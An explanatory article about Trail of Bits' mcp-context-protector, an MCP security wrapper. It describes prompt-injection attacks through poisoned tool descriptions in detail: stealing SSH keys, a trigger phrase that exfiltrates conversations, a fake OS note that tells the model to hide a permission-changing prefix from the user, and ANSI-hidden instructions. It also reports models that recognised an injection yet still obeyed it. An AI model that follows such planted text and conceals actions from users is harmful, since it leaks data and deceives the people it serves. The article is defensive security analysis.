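# mcp-context-protector: Trail of Bits' security wrapper for the Model Context Protocol

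## How an MCP server can steer a model before any tool is called

mcp-context-protector is an open-source security program for AI applications that reach outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The security firm Trail of Bits released it in beta on 28 July 2025 and explained it in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025). The program sits between an AI application and the tool servers it connects to, and it keeps a server's text away from the model until a person has approved that text.

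Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. By May 2026, the US National Security Agency was calling it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the MCP software kits above 400 million. Trail of Bits built mcp-context-protector because of an attack on MCP that it had described in April 2025 as "line jumping", in which a server's text changes what the model does even if nobody uses the server's tools.

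### From connection to context window

The host application is the program the user runs, such as the chatbot Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. An MCP server is a program, on the user's machine or on the internet, that offers tools. A tool might read a file, query a database or send an email. The host contains the model and, for each server, a client that manages the connection.

A tool's description reaches the model like this:

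1. The user adds a server to the host application's configuration, and a client connects to it.
2. The client sends a request called `tools/list`.
3. The server returns a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary prose and an input schema, which names the tool's parameters and can describe each of those in prose as well.
4. The host application copies the entries into the context window, meaning all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output.
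5. The user asks for something. If the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the arguments, and the server's result goes into the context window too.

In *Tools* (2026), a page of the current Model Context Protocol specification, the example tool `get_weather` has a seven-word description. However, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the description field has no length limit, no rules about content and no security label that software could read. Its main reader is the model, which receives it in the same stream of text as the user's requests, although the specification calls it a human-readable description.

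The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that host applications show a confirmation prompt. Both are worded as "SHOULD", so neither is required, and both concern the tool call, which happens after the description is already in the model's context. The specification also recommends making clear to the user which tools the model can see, but a host can do that without showing their full descriptions.

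The July 2026 revision changed much of the protocol and dropped lasting sessions between client and server (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but it kept `tools/list` and its free-text descriptions.

### Line jumping, tool poisoning and prompt injection

In line jumping, a server's descriptions contain a prompt injection that affects the model before it calls any of that server's tools. Trail of Bits coined the term on 21 April 2025 in *Jumping the line*.

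A poisoned tool description is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it and the model follows it as an instruction. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes often about the problem, attributed it to models trusting any sufficiently convincing text that reaches them. Usually that text is in a web page, email or document that the model reads only if a task leads it there. A poisoned tool description enters the context window whatever the task, first when the client connects to the server and then in every later conversation for as long as the server stays installed.

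Invariant Labs, an AI agent security company, described this technique before Trail of Bits did. Its *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, called it tool poisoning, and Trail of Bits acknowledged the earlier name. Invariant's first example was a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to read the user's SSH private key, a file that lets its holder log in to other machines, and to pass the contents in a spare parameter. This version works only if the model calls the malicious tool, because that call sends out the key.

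Invariant also tested an attack that needs no such call. It connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one with a similar addition tool. That tool's description contained a false rule about the trusted server's email tool, and Cursor then sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient.

"Tool poisoning" and "line jumping" refer to nearly the same attack, but the first is named for what the attacker tampers with and the second for when the tampering takes effect. The timing is more useful to anyone designing a defence, because a check on tool calls runs after the text has reached the model. Trail of Bits' July announcement also extended "line jumping" to include server instructions, the general guidance a server can send alongside its individual tool descriptions.

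### The two promises

Trail of Bits argued that line jumping breaks MCP's promises that a tool can do harm only when the model calls it with the user's consent, and that servers are isolated from each other. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification then in force, a server should not read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the host application was responsible for enforcing those boundaries.

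According to this argument, both promises fail because every server's descriptions end up in one context window. An attacker who wants something from another server needs no channel to it. The attacker writes the request into a description, and the model carries it out using the other server's tools, so keeping the connections separate does not prevent the attack.

I think this is right about isolation; about consent it goes too far. 

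Text in a context window cannot run a command by itself. If the host application asks before each call, the user still sees the harmful command and can refuse it, although Trail of Bits wrote that malicious servers can "completely bypass" the consent rule. However, the prompt shows a familiar tool from a trusted server and gives no sign that another server's description shaped the request.

The argument therefore depends on people approving actions they should reject, and Trail of Bits gave two reasons to expect that. Several AI code editors, including Cursor, Cline and Windsurf, let users turn on automatic execution, which removes the approval prompt. People also tend to consult an AI assistant about things they don't know well. A developer working in an unfamiliar language would find it hard to spot a harmful addition to a plausible command. Trail of Bits calls the result "human-as-the-rubber-stamp".

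These reasons are plausible, but Trail of Bits did not test them on users. There is better evidence that the prompts themselves are poor. Invariant Labs found that Cursor's confirmation dialog, even when expanded, did not show the full input to a tool, so the user could not see the stolen SSH key. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven host applications in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every parameter, but the user had to scroll sideways to see a long value in full. Five of the seven did not statically check the descriptions servers sent them.

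Some attacks would never trigger an approval prompt because the model only outputs text. *Jumping the line* lists one tool description that leads the model to write subtly insecure code, and another that leads it to omit security alerts when it reports on a system. If such attacks work, they escape the consent rule, though the post only sketches them.

A malicious remote server has no access to the user's disk, but the user's AI agent often does, so tricking the model can expose files the server couldn't read itself. A commenter made this point in an April 2025 discussion of *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, an article about Invariant's findings. They were replying to another commenter's objection that anyone who installs a malicious server is already compromised. That objection is largely correct for local servers, which run with the user's own rights and can read the SSH keys directly,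 without tricking a model.

### Two demonstrations

The example attack in the 21 April post uses a tool for describing the user's workstation. The tool's description contains a false note that the operating system, which has an invented name, differs from Linux only in requiring every command to begin with a certain prefix. The prefix is a real Linux command that, according to Trail of Bits, gives every account on the machine read and write access to the user's home directory. In the note, each part of the prefix has an innocent technical meaning, and the model is told there is no need to mention any of this to the user.

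Sample questions follow. The model is supposed to call the tool for some of them, and to apply the note without calling anything for others, such as how much disk space is left. The second group makes this line jumping in the strict sense, because the model adds the harmful prefix to the correct disk space command without any call to the malicious server. Trail of Bits reported that the host applications and models it tried, including Claude Desktop, followed the note.

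Two days later, the firm's *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* described an attack that steals data through a tool presented as a spellchecker. The tool's description contains instructions for the model to watch for the words "thank you" anywhere in the conversation and, when they appear, to call the tool immediately with the entire conversation as input. Much of the remaining text pressures the model to obey, using invented compliance duties and warnings against exceptions. When the user thanks the chatbot during a normal chat, the attacker receives the conversation up to that point.

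Unlike the operating-system trick, this attack has to end in a call to the malicious tool, because the call sends the conversation to the server. It breaks the isolation promise, since the server obtains the full conversation. It doesn't formally break the consent rule, because a host application that asks the user before every call would also ask before this one. Before the call, the tool description only sets the trigger.

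Trail of Bits still considered it the better attack. Slipping a malicious server into a registry or an open-source project can be slow and expensive, and a single discovery can waste all that effort. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, was added piece by piece over nearly two years. Running strange commands on a victim's machine makes discovery more likely. A trigger phrase keeps the attack inactive most of the time, and the attacker can choose a trigger that is likely to accompany valuable data, such as a number formatted like a bank account number or a string formatted like a cloud access key.

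### How often it works

The two posts show that the attacks worked on some products in the spring of 2025, but neither gives a success rate, the number of attempts, or a full list of models. Other groups published measurements later.

*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the variant in which the model never calls the poisoned tool. A user asks for something harmless, such as reading a file. The poisoned tool's description falsely states that compliance rules require a more powerful tool on a trusted server, such as one that can overwrite files, to run first. The attack counts as successful if the model calls the more powerful tool.

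The researchers used one model to draft these descriptions, another to judge whether they looked malicious, and a third to try them on sample requests. The drafting model then used both results to revise its text, for up to three rounds. The test used 12 agent settings and 548 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark built on 45 real MCP servers.

The attack success rate ranged from 7.4% for Qwen3-8b with reasoning off to 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 4.3% and 48.2% for the benchmark's hand-written descriptions on the same two models. Turning reasoning on raised the rate from 7.4% to 40.5% for Qwen3-8b and from 28.8% to 69.9% for the larger Qwen3-32b. However, each setting had only one run, and a success means only that the model called the wrong tool, with no check for resulting harm. The models were also much weaker than the best available in 2026.

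Shaikh and Montaruli's study is closer to current practice. Between 22 and 24 July 2026, they ran 18 models through 12 set-ups: 11 agent frameworks and, as a baseline, OpenAI's plain API. Each agent had access to a benign server, with tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious server that delivered 45 attack scenarios in turn. They planted a file containing a secret and used a decoy web server to stand in for the attacker's. An attack succeeded if the agent sent a tool call that served the attacker's purpose, such as one containing the secret or the decoy's address, or if the decoy received a request.

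Of the 9,215 combinations that produced a verdict, 2,113 were successes, or 22.9%. For the 26 scenarios that attacked through the tool description, the nearest match to line jumping, the rate was 27.2%. The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the twelve set-ups fell between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the twelve contained a deliberate check on descriptions. The choice of model made an enormous difference, as a selection from Shaikh and Montaruli's results shows:

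| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The overall figure combines outcomes of very different severity. The secret reached the decoy in only 255 cases, or 2.8% of the total. That understates the danger, because 1,067 of the successes were calls to tools on the malicious server. The researchers' dummy tools only logged these calls, but a real attacker would have received whatever they contained. About half of the successes therefore resemble the "thank you" attack, which ends with a call to the attacker's own tool. In another 742 cases, a request reached the decoy through the honest server's web tools. Trail of Bits had warned about this relay between supposedly isolated servers.

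The models at the top of the table resisted most of these attacks, but the results don't show that better models have solved the problem. The scenarios came from published techniques, and a model may have seen similar ones in training. Nobody rewrote a description after it failed, as Li and colleagues' system did. Rates also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 fell for 3.6% of the attacks here and for 66.0% of the hand-written ones in Li and colleagues' experiment. A model that recognises an attack may also still fall for it. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model explicitly identified the prompt injection and then sent the call anyway.

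A poisoned description succeeds about half the time against Amazon Nova Pro, so a check outside the model can add a lot of protection. For users of Claude Fable 5, the main reason to add such a check is to guard against attacks that were not tested in this study.

### API keys in readable files

The fourth post in Trail of Bits' series, *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (30 April 2025), describes a different kind of flaw, which an attacker can exploit without fooling a model. Many MCP servers need an API key, in effect a long-lived password for an outside service, and Trail of Bits found such keys in plaintext files that other users of the same machine could read.

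Some servers, including the official ones for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab, took their keys from configuration files, and on macOS every account could read Claude Desktop's configuration file. Users type other keys into the chat, and Cursor and Windsurf kept conversation logs that every account could also read. A community-built server for the design tool Figma combined both problems. It accepted the user's access token through a tool call, then saved it to a file that everyone could read and, on some systems, change. An attacker who could change the file could substitute a token for their own account, and the victim would then save confidential designs there.

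Trail of Bits recommended two conventional remedies. One is to use short-lived tokens issued through OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. The other is to use the encrypted credential stores built into desktop operating systems. As a last resort, users can tighten the file permissions themselves.

mcp-context-protector does none of this. The README, Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector*, has a table that pairs risks with controls. It covers line jumping, changes to a server after approval (known as rug pulls), deception through terminal control characters, and other prompt injection. It has no entry for stored keys. The firm's product page, *Model Context Protocol*, does advertise protection against "credential theft". That is fair enough for keys that a user types into a chat and a malicious server then tries to collect, but for keys on disk the same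 page recommends OAuth, credential managers and proper file permissions. Wrapping a server could even create one more copy. According to the README, the wrapper keeps its approved servers in a JSON file and identifies each local one by the command that launches it, so a key passed on the command line would presumably end up in that file as well.

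## Pinning: approving a server's text once and blocking later changes

Trust-on-first-use pinning is much older than MCP. Its best-known use is in SSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. The first time a user connects to a machine, the SSH client displays a fingerprint of the machine's public key and asks whether to continue. If the user agrees, the client stores the key and checks it on every later connection. If the key has changed, the client warns the user and normally refuses to connect, because an attacker may be posing as the machine.

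mcp-context-protector pins the text of the instructions, tool descriptions and input parameters that a server shows the model, whereas SSH pins a key that identifies a machine. A key contains nothing a user can judge, so most people accept it and hope that no attacker was there the first time. A person can read a tool description and object to it, and the wrapper blocks a new server until somebody has reviewed and approved its text. This makes "trust on first use" a slightly misleading name. The FAQ on Trail of Bits' product page adds to the confusion by defining pinning as a record of certificates or cryptographic fingerprints, which describes SSH better than this tool.

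Pinning is meant to stop the rug pull, in which a server turns harmful after the user has approved it. In an example from Invariant Labs, retold in a post on DEV Community, a user approves a tool that returns a random fact of the day. The server later replaces the tool's description with an instruction to redirect the user's WhatsApp messages to another number, with the full chat history attached. MCP lets a server change its tool definitions between listings and has no built-in check that would make the host application ask for approval again.

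### The approval procedure

Trail of Bits' README and source code give this sequence:

1. The user edits the host application's configuration so that it launches the wrapper, and gives the wrapper the real server's launch command or URL.
2. The wrapper connects to the downstream server, fetches its instructions and tools, and looks for the server in a database file, `servers.json`. It finds no entry, so it saves the configuration as unapproved.
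3. When the host asks for the list of tools, the wrapper leaves out all of the server's tools and offers one of its own, `context-protector-block`, whose description gives the number of blocked tools.
4. The user runs the wrapper in a terminal with the option `--review-server` and the same command or URL. The wrapper connects again, displays the configuration and asks for approval.
5. If the user approves, the wrapper records this in `servers.json`, and the user restarts the host application.
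6. The wrapper repeats the comparison at every new connection, and whenever the server sends a notice that its tools have changed.

One of Trail of Bits' automated tests checks that the names of hidden tools don't leak during the third step. It fails if any of them appear in the tool list or in the error messages that blocked calls return.

The documentation has small errors. According to the README, every configuration in `servers.json` is approved, but the code also stores unapproved configurations there, with a status field to distinguish them. The help text from `context-protector-block` refers the user to a `--list-server` option that is missing from the README's list of options.

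### What the wrapper compares

Trail of Bits' code computes a SHA-256 hash of the server instructions and a separate one for each tool. A hash is a short string calculated from a text, and changing a single character of the text changes the hash. Each tool's hash covers its name, description, parameters and output schema, which describes the form of the results.

The code looks up tools by name and sorts their parameters before hashing, so a server can list either in any order without triggering a block. The order has no meaning, so an alert about it would waste the user's attention.

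In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, the developer jkelly-dev1 tested 20 ways of computing a pin against eight hostile changes and three harmless ones. A pin on the exact bytes of the whole tool definition caught seven of the hostile changes but also flagged all three harmless ones. Sorting the fields first removed one false alarm without missing any more hostile changes. Stripping invisible characters and tidying spaces removed another, but the pin then missed an attack that uses invisible characters to make a description display in a different order from the one the model reads. mcp-context-protector sorts the fields but leaves the text unchanged, so even correcting a double space will block a tool.

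A pin that covered only the name and description, with sorted fields, caught two of the eight. Most of the others were in fields that an approval screen doesn't usually show, such as a tool's display title or a label that marks it as read-only. mcp-context-protector doesn't hash those two fields either, but it doesn't forward them. It rebuilds each tool from the name, description, parameters and output schema before passing it on, and it reduces each parameter to a type, a description and a list of allowed values. This keeps changes in the dropped fields from reaching the model, but the model also loses any description nested inside a complex parameter.

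The wrapper identifies a server by its connection type plus its launch command or URL. Renaming the server in the host's settings has no effect, but after any edit to the command, however trivial, the wrapper treats the server as new and requires a full review. Identifying a server by the name it reports for itself is worse. When jkelly-dev1 tied a pin to that name, a second server could claim it, copy an approved tool exactly and inherit the approval. A pin tied to the launch command did not match the second server.

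If a server changes a description without sending a notice, the wrapper won't detect the change until the next connection. Until then, the wrapper answers the host from its own copy of the tool list, so the model keeps getting the approved text.

### One server, four changes

Suppose a user has approved a calendar server with the tools `list_events`, `create_event` and `delete_event`. The table shows what happens if the server then makes one change.

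| Change | Blocked | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| The description of `create_event` | `create_event` | The other two tools |
| A new tool, `share_calendar` | `share_calendar` | The three approved tools |
| The server instructions | All tools | None of the tools |
| Only the code behind `create_event` | Nothing | All three tools, one with new behaviour |

Trail of Bits' tests confirm the database logic for text changes. They also cover the removal of a tool, which needs no new approval.

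When the wrapper blocks a single tool, it gives the host no explanation. The code offers `context-protector-block` only when it has blocked the whole server, so `create_event` would disappear from the tool list. A user who didn't know about the update might well think this was a bug.

The wrapper blocks everything when a server has new instructions, because instructions can affect how the model uses every tool. However, when the wrapper connects to the host, its code sends only a name, a version number and a list of capabilities. It doesn't appear to pass on the downstream server's instructions, even approved ones. If so, the model is safe from poisoned instructions even if the user approves them, but a server that relies on its instructions will work less well behind the wrapper.

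In the last row, every hash still matches, so the wrapper would forward calls to `create_event` as before, even if the tool now sent a copy of each appointment to a stranger.

### Resources and prompts

MCP servers can offer resources and prompts as well as tools. Resources are data for reading, such as files or database records, and prompts are ready-made message templates.

In the copy of the source code on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, the wrapper passes resources through whether or not the user has approved the server, and comments in the code describe this as intended. This differs from Trail of Bits' announcement, which said that the wrapper treats a new server as untrusted and "blocks all of its features". One of Trail of Bits' tests checks that a resource can be read from an unapproved server. Another checks that an approved server's tools keep working without a new review after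 the server replaces one resource with another.

Unreviewed resources are a less serious problem than unreviewed tool descriptions, because hosts normally load a resource only when the user or the application selects it, whereas they include tool descriptions in every conversation. But a host that shows the model a list of available resources would pass on names and descriptions that nobody had reviewed.

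The wrapper withholds a server's prompts until the user approves the server, but it never hashes them. When the server reports that its prompts have changed, the wrapper only forwards the notice, so a server could get approved with harmless prompts and replace them later. Trail of Bits promised in its announcement that no configuration change can bring new text into the context window without manual approval, but this is true only for tools and instructions.

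### A server that is malicious from the first day

A pin shows that a text has not changed since it was approved, but does not show that the text was safe. If the reviewer approves a poisoned description, the wrapper will deliver it in every later conversation.

Pinning therefore depends on the first review. An attentive reader should be suspicious of the long, odd description of the "thank you" spellchecker. The false note about the operating system is harder to spot, and a reviewer who doesn't know the Linux command in its prefix might approve it. The wrapper can have a guardrail check the text during the review, but the person still makes the decision.

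The wrapper has to launch a local server to get its descriptions, so malicious startup code runs before the user can review them. That code could even write its own approval into `servers.json`, an ordinary file in the user's home directory. Remote servers don't have this problem because their code runs on someone else's machine.

### Harm in the code

The best-known malicious MCP server so far, postmark-mcp, relied on malicious code rather than a poisoned description. It was a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, that let AI agents send email through Postmark. In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported that, after 15 harmless releases, version 1.0.16 had added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every message to an outside address.

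That change is inside the function that sends the email and requires no new wording in the tool's description or parameters. If the text did stay the same, as Koi's account of a one-line change suggests, mcp-context-protector would have found matching hashes and let the new version run, even though the change was a rug pull.

Specifying an exact package version in the launch command helps a little. The user then has to edit the command to upgrade, and the wrapper treats the result as a new server. The review still covers only the text, but the user knows about the update. If the command specifies the latest release instead, new code can arrive without any change to the command.

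Checking who published the code doesn't solve the problem either. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built five MCP servers and wrote 52 updates that contained hidden code. Every update carried a valid signature from the expected publisher and still did its advertised job. The researchers planted random marker strings in protected documents and recorded what reached outside destinations. With signature checks and a pinned publisher key as the only defence, protected data leaked in 114 of 153 attack runs (74.5%). In six of those runs, data leaked only because the agent forwarded a tool's reply. The tools themselves caused the leaks in the other 108.

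This experiment pinned publisher keys, not descriptions, so it did not test mcp-context-protector. A publisher key is closer to what SSH pins, since it establishes where something came from. But the harmful part was in the code, and there is no reason to expect pinning descriptions to work better against it. The 74.5% figure also does not measure how common such tools are, because the researchers wrote the attacks to get past signatures.

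Inspecting the code before approval missed many of the malicious updates. An automated scan flagged only one of the 52 once the researchers had obfuscated them, and a short trial run with bait data flagged 28. Restricting the destinations a tool could contact and labelling its output cut the leaks to 51 of 153 runs. Some tools still leaked data by hiding it in permitted traffic. One kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and attached it to a later, authorised request to a text-recognition service.

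Aun and colleagues succeeded by running each call in disposable copies of the tool and giving each copy only the information its destination was allowed to receive. They detected no leaks in the 153 runs. Their method limits what a tool's code can disclose, so it could work alongside a description pin, which restricts the tool descriptions the model reads to approved text.

### Harmless updates and tired reviewers

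Most changes to a server are innocent, but the wrapper blocks them too. Trail of Bits acknowledged in its announcement that a company whose server gives access to a large API might update the server every time the API changes, and that users who face constant reviews will start to miss signs of an attack or stop using the tool. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists this "consent fatigue" in a different category from rug pulls because the two need different remedies. In this wrapper, the remedy for rug pulls adds to consent fatigue.

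How bad this gets depends on how often real servers change their text, and the available measurements only put bounds on that. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions, an average of 18 each. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Among the servers published on npm, the most common changes were new tool descriptions and new tools, both of which trigger a block. These figures cover each server's whole history, so they can't be converted into reviews per month.

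*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 89 days in the spring and summer of 2026 and found that 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. At that rate, someone with ten servers would see a changed description about once every three months. But these descriptions are the registry's own summaries, limited to 100 characters, and the wrapper compares far more text, so the real number of interruptions is probably higher, perhaps much higher.

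Bharti also found that three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed any part of their registry entry, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. If changes to tool descriptions follow the same pattern, most users will rarely have to review a server again, and a few will have to do so constantly because of one or two servers that change often.

The software doesn't encourage tired users to review carefully. When several servers are waiting, the review screen has an "approve all" option, which Trail of Bits' tests show needs only one "yes" to confirm. However, the code contains a routine that shows a changed tool's old and new wording side by side, which should make a second review much shorter than the first.

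For servers that change often, Trail of Bits recommends that organisations have security engineers review updates centrally instead of leaving this to each user. This is sensible, because security engineers are more likely to recognise a dangerous command. It is also a concession, because Trail of Bits offers central review in its announcement as an alternative to individuals protecting themselves with a tool like this one. A company could try to combine the two by having its security team distribute a reviewed approval file, since the wrapper has an option for choosing which file it uses. The launch commands, including any file paths, would have to be identical on every machine, or the wrapper would treat each server as new.

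## Scanning tool responses and exposing hidden terminal codes

Pinning works on text that a server sends in advance. It can't cover tool responses, because they need to vary between calls. If a user approves an honest server that fetches web pages, and one of those pages contains a prompt injection, the injection arrives in a tool response without changing any pinned hash.

In September 2025, Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, commented on Trail of Bits' announcement in a post on the weblog mbgsec. He liked the blocking of changed descriptions but wrote that it "isn't comprehensive", because injections can arrive in tool results at runtime. The post was then edited to note that a separate module covers these. That module passes tool responses to a guardrail, a separate program that checks them for attacks, and holds back any that the guardrail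 flags. It is off unless the user launches the wrapper with `--guardrail-provider`.

### From an alert to a released response

The README and source code from Trail of Bits give this sequence:

1. The model calls a tool. The wrapper forwards the call to the downstream server, which runs the tool and returns a result.
2. The wrapper joins the text parts of the result into one string and gives it to the guardrail, along with the tool's name and the arguments of the call.
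3. If the guardrail raises an alert, the wrapper saves the text in a file, `quarantine.json`, with a random ID, the details of the call and the guardrail's reason.
4. The host application receives a message in place of the response. It contains the tool's name, the arguments, the guardrail's explanation and the option for reviewing the response.
5. The user runs the wrapper in a terminal with `--review-quarantine`, reads the response and decides whether the alert was a false positive.
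6. If the user approves the response, the wrapper marks it as released. The model can then call a tool named `quarantine_release` with the ID. The wrapper returns the original text and deletes it from the file, so each response can be retrieved only once.

The model can request a quarantined response at any time, but `quarantine_release` only checks the mark and cannot set it. If the model could set the mark, the quarantine would be of little use, since the attacker is trying to control the model. One of Trail of Bits' automated tests requests an unreleased response and checks that the wrapper refuses the request and keeps the response.

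This separation is weaker for coding agents, which often have access to the user's files. Like `servers.json`, `quarantine.json` is an ordinary file, and it contains the full flagged text. An agent that can read the file wouldn't need `quarantine_release` to see the flagged text, and one that can edit the file could presumably set the mark itself.

Trail of Bits' quarantine code also seems to have a bug in the release step. The review command runs as a separate process and writes the mark to the file, but the running wrapper looks up the response in its own memory. It reloads the file only when it starts or quarantines another response, so a model requesting the release would be refused until the next alert or restart. The test of a successful release wouldn't catch this, because it marks the response before creating the wrapper. The bug fails safely, but a user who has just approved a response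 and sees the wrapper refuse it may well turn the guardrail off.

### What the guardrail reads

The scan happens after the tool runs, so it can't protect anything the model sends to the tool. In the "thank you" attack, the attacker already has the conversation by the time the guardrail examines the spellchecker's reply.

Trail of Bits' code covers incoming text unevenly. The table also includes the replacement of terminal escape codes, a separate feature explained at the end of this section.

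| Text from the server | Guardrail scan | Escape codes replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a tool response | Every response, if the user has chosen a guardrail | If the user turns this on |
| Images and embedded resources in a tool response | No | No |
| Protocol error messages | No | No |
| Resources | No | No |
| Prompts | No | If the user turns this on |
| Instructions and tool descriptions | On request during review, as advice | Automatically during review |

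A malicious server can exploit the gaps in scanning. It can return a text document as an MCP embedded resource, which the wrapper forwards unscanned. It can also answer a call with a protocol error, whose text the wrapper copies into its own error message without scanning it. A benign server that relays a hostile web page will usually return the page as ordinary text, which the module scans, so the module handles Bargury's objection better than it handles a server built to evade scanning.

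If the guardrail fails, the wrapper logs the error and lets the response through. This keeps the agent working, but the user sees nothing in the chat to suggest that scanning has stopped. Pinning, by contrast, blocks whatever it doesn't recognise.

A guardrail alert about a tool response automatically holds the response back, whereas an alert during a review of a server's configuration is only advice to the reviewer. This is reasonable, since the reviewer has to make a decision anyway.

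### LlamaFirewall's classifier

The wrapper shipped with support for one guardrail, LlamaFirewall, an open-source toolkit from Meta. A later copy of Trail of Bits' README still lists only LlamaFirewall, but developers can write adapters for other guardrails.

Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* lists three components. Prompt Guard 2 classifies text, AlignmentCheck audits an agent's reasoning, and CodeShield looks for insecure code in a model's output. AlignmentCheck needs the conversation history, which the wrapper doesn't have, so Prompt Guard 2 is the relevant component for prompt injection in tool responses.

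Prompt Guard 2 is small for a language model, with 86 million parameters in the default multilingual version and 22 million in an English-only version. It estimates the probability that a piece of text is malicious and labels the text benign or malicious. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, Meta dropped the first version's separate "injection" category and focused on explicit attacks.

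Mozilla.ai also measured how well it works, on three sets of prompts:

- Prompts from Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. The classifier flagged 97.3% of them.
- NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. It wrongly flagged 3.2%.
- A dataset from the company deepset that mixes injections with ordinary requests. Its F1 score was 0.235.

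The F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), combines precision (P), the share of alerts that are real attacks, with recall (R), the share of attacks that raise an alert. A perfect classifier scores 1. If Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on the deepset data, its score of 0.235 would mean it caught about 13% of the attacks. With that score, it could have caught more only if it also raised many false alarms, which the NotInject result makes less likely.

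The gap between 97.3% and about 13% fits the focus on explicit attacks. Gandalf players often tell the model outright to ignore its instructions. The false note about the operating system in Trail of Bits' first demonstration contains nothing so obvious and reads like technical documentation, so a classifier that looks for explicit commands could easily let it through.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem, because most tool responses are harmless. If 10 of every 10,000 responses contained an attack, then at the Gandalf and NotInject rates the classifier would catch nearly all 10 but also quarantine about 315 harmless responses, sending the user to a terminal to read each one. Only about 3% of its alerts would be real. If it caught only 13% of attacks, it would find one or two, with the same 315 false alarms. The true number of false alarms should be lower, because real tool responses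 probably contain fewer misleading words than NotInject does, but none of the three datasets consists of tool responses.

Attackers can get past a classifier like this by adapting their text to it, although, as a November 2025 entry on mbgsec points out, the text must still work on the model behind it. Bargury's *Why Aren't We Making Any Progress In Security From AI* calls guardrails "soft boundaries". They are statistical, so some text will always get through, whereas getting past a "hard boundary" enforced by ordinary software requires a bug. Bargury still thinks soft boundaries are useful, citing ChatGPT's refusal to store a malicious memory planted in a Google Drive document. In mcp-context-protector, the hash comparison is a hard boundary and the scan is a soft one, so a response that passes the scan may still be unsafe.

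Bargury points out another limitation. A guardrail could reasonably be stricter when the conversation contains sensitive data, but this one can't detect that because the wrapper doesn't see the conversation. The code has a field for passing context to the guardrail, but the wrapper currently leaves it empty.

### Text that a terminal hides

Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*, published on 29 April 2025, described how a server can hide text from even a careful reader. The technique uses ANSI escape sequences, character codes that a terminal does not print but interprets as commands to change colour, move the cursor or clear the screen. The model still receives all the characters, including any hidden text.

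Trail of Bits tested this on version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal, which did not filter escape sequences out of tool descriptions or responses. In the demonstration, a tool returns a bland description of the user's computers. It includes an instruction that the Windows machines must download Python packages from a certain address on the local network. An escape sequence before the instruction sets the text to white on the terminal's default background, and another after it restores the normal colours. The user sees at most a gap, but the model still receives the instruction and recommends the attacker's server as a source of packages, which could put malicious code into whatever the user is building.

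The colour trick works only on a light background, because the sentence would be visible on a dark one. Other methods in the post don't have this weakness. A server can move the cursor back over a malicious instruction and print a harmless message on top of it, such as the result of a supposed security scan. It can also clear the screen after a longer instruction, then print blank lines so that the text seems to have scrolled away. Terminal links can display one address and open another, which deceives the user without involving the model.

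The test covered only an early version of one program, so it doesn't establish how current terminal agents behave. Trail of Bits suggested that other programs might be vulnerable but didn't test them. The attacker also doesn't need to run the server. Bright Security's *AESI*, the documentation for a commercial security test, describes servers that fetch outside content and pass on the terminal codes in it unchanged.

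### Replacing one byte

Each of these sequences begins with the escape character, a single byte with the hexadecimal value 1b. The wrapper replaces that byte with the letters ESC. Here is the sequence that hides the sentence about Python packages:

| | Content | Effect in a terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Before | byte 1b, then `[38;5;231;49m` | Prints nothing and turns the following text white |
| After | `ESC[38;5;231;49m` | Prints these 16 characters and changes nothing |

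The hidden sentence now appears in the normal colour with an odd string in front of it. Trail of Bits replaced the byte instead of deleting the whole sequence so that the user can see that the tool description contained a code, since there are few legitimate reasons for one to be there.

The model still reads the sentence. This matters little during a configuration review, because the user can refuse the server before the model receives any of its text. But a tool response goes straight to the model unless the guardrail flags it, so the visible code only gives the user a chance to notice and be suspicious of what the model does next.

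The feature is on by default only in configuration reviews, though Bargury praised it as a "default on policy". In normal use, it is off until the user sets `--visualize-ansi-codes`. Even then, the wrapper forwards approved tool descriptions with their escape codes intact.

Tool responses get some protection, apparently by accident. The wrapper converts text-only responses to JSON before passing them on. By default, Python's JSON encoder writes control characters and all non-English letters as printable codes. The escape byte becomes `\u001b`, which a terminal prints harmlessly unless the host application decodes the JSON again. The code comments give backward compatibility as the reason for this conversion and don't mention security. Responses that include an image or an embedded resource aren't converted, so they don't get this protection.

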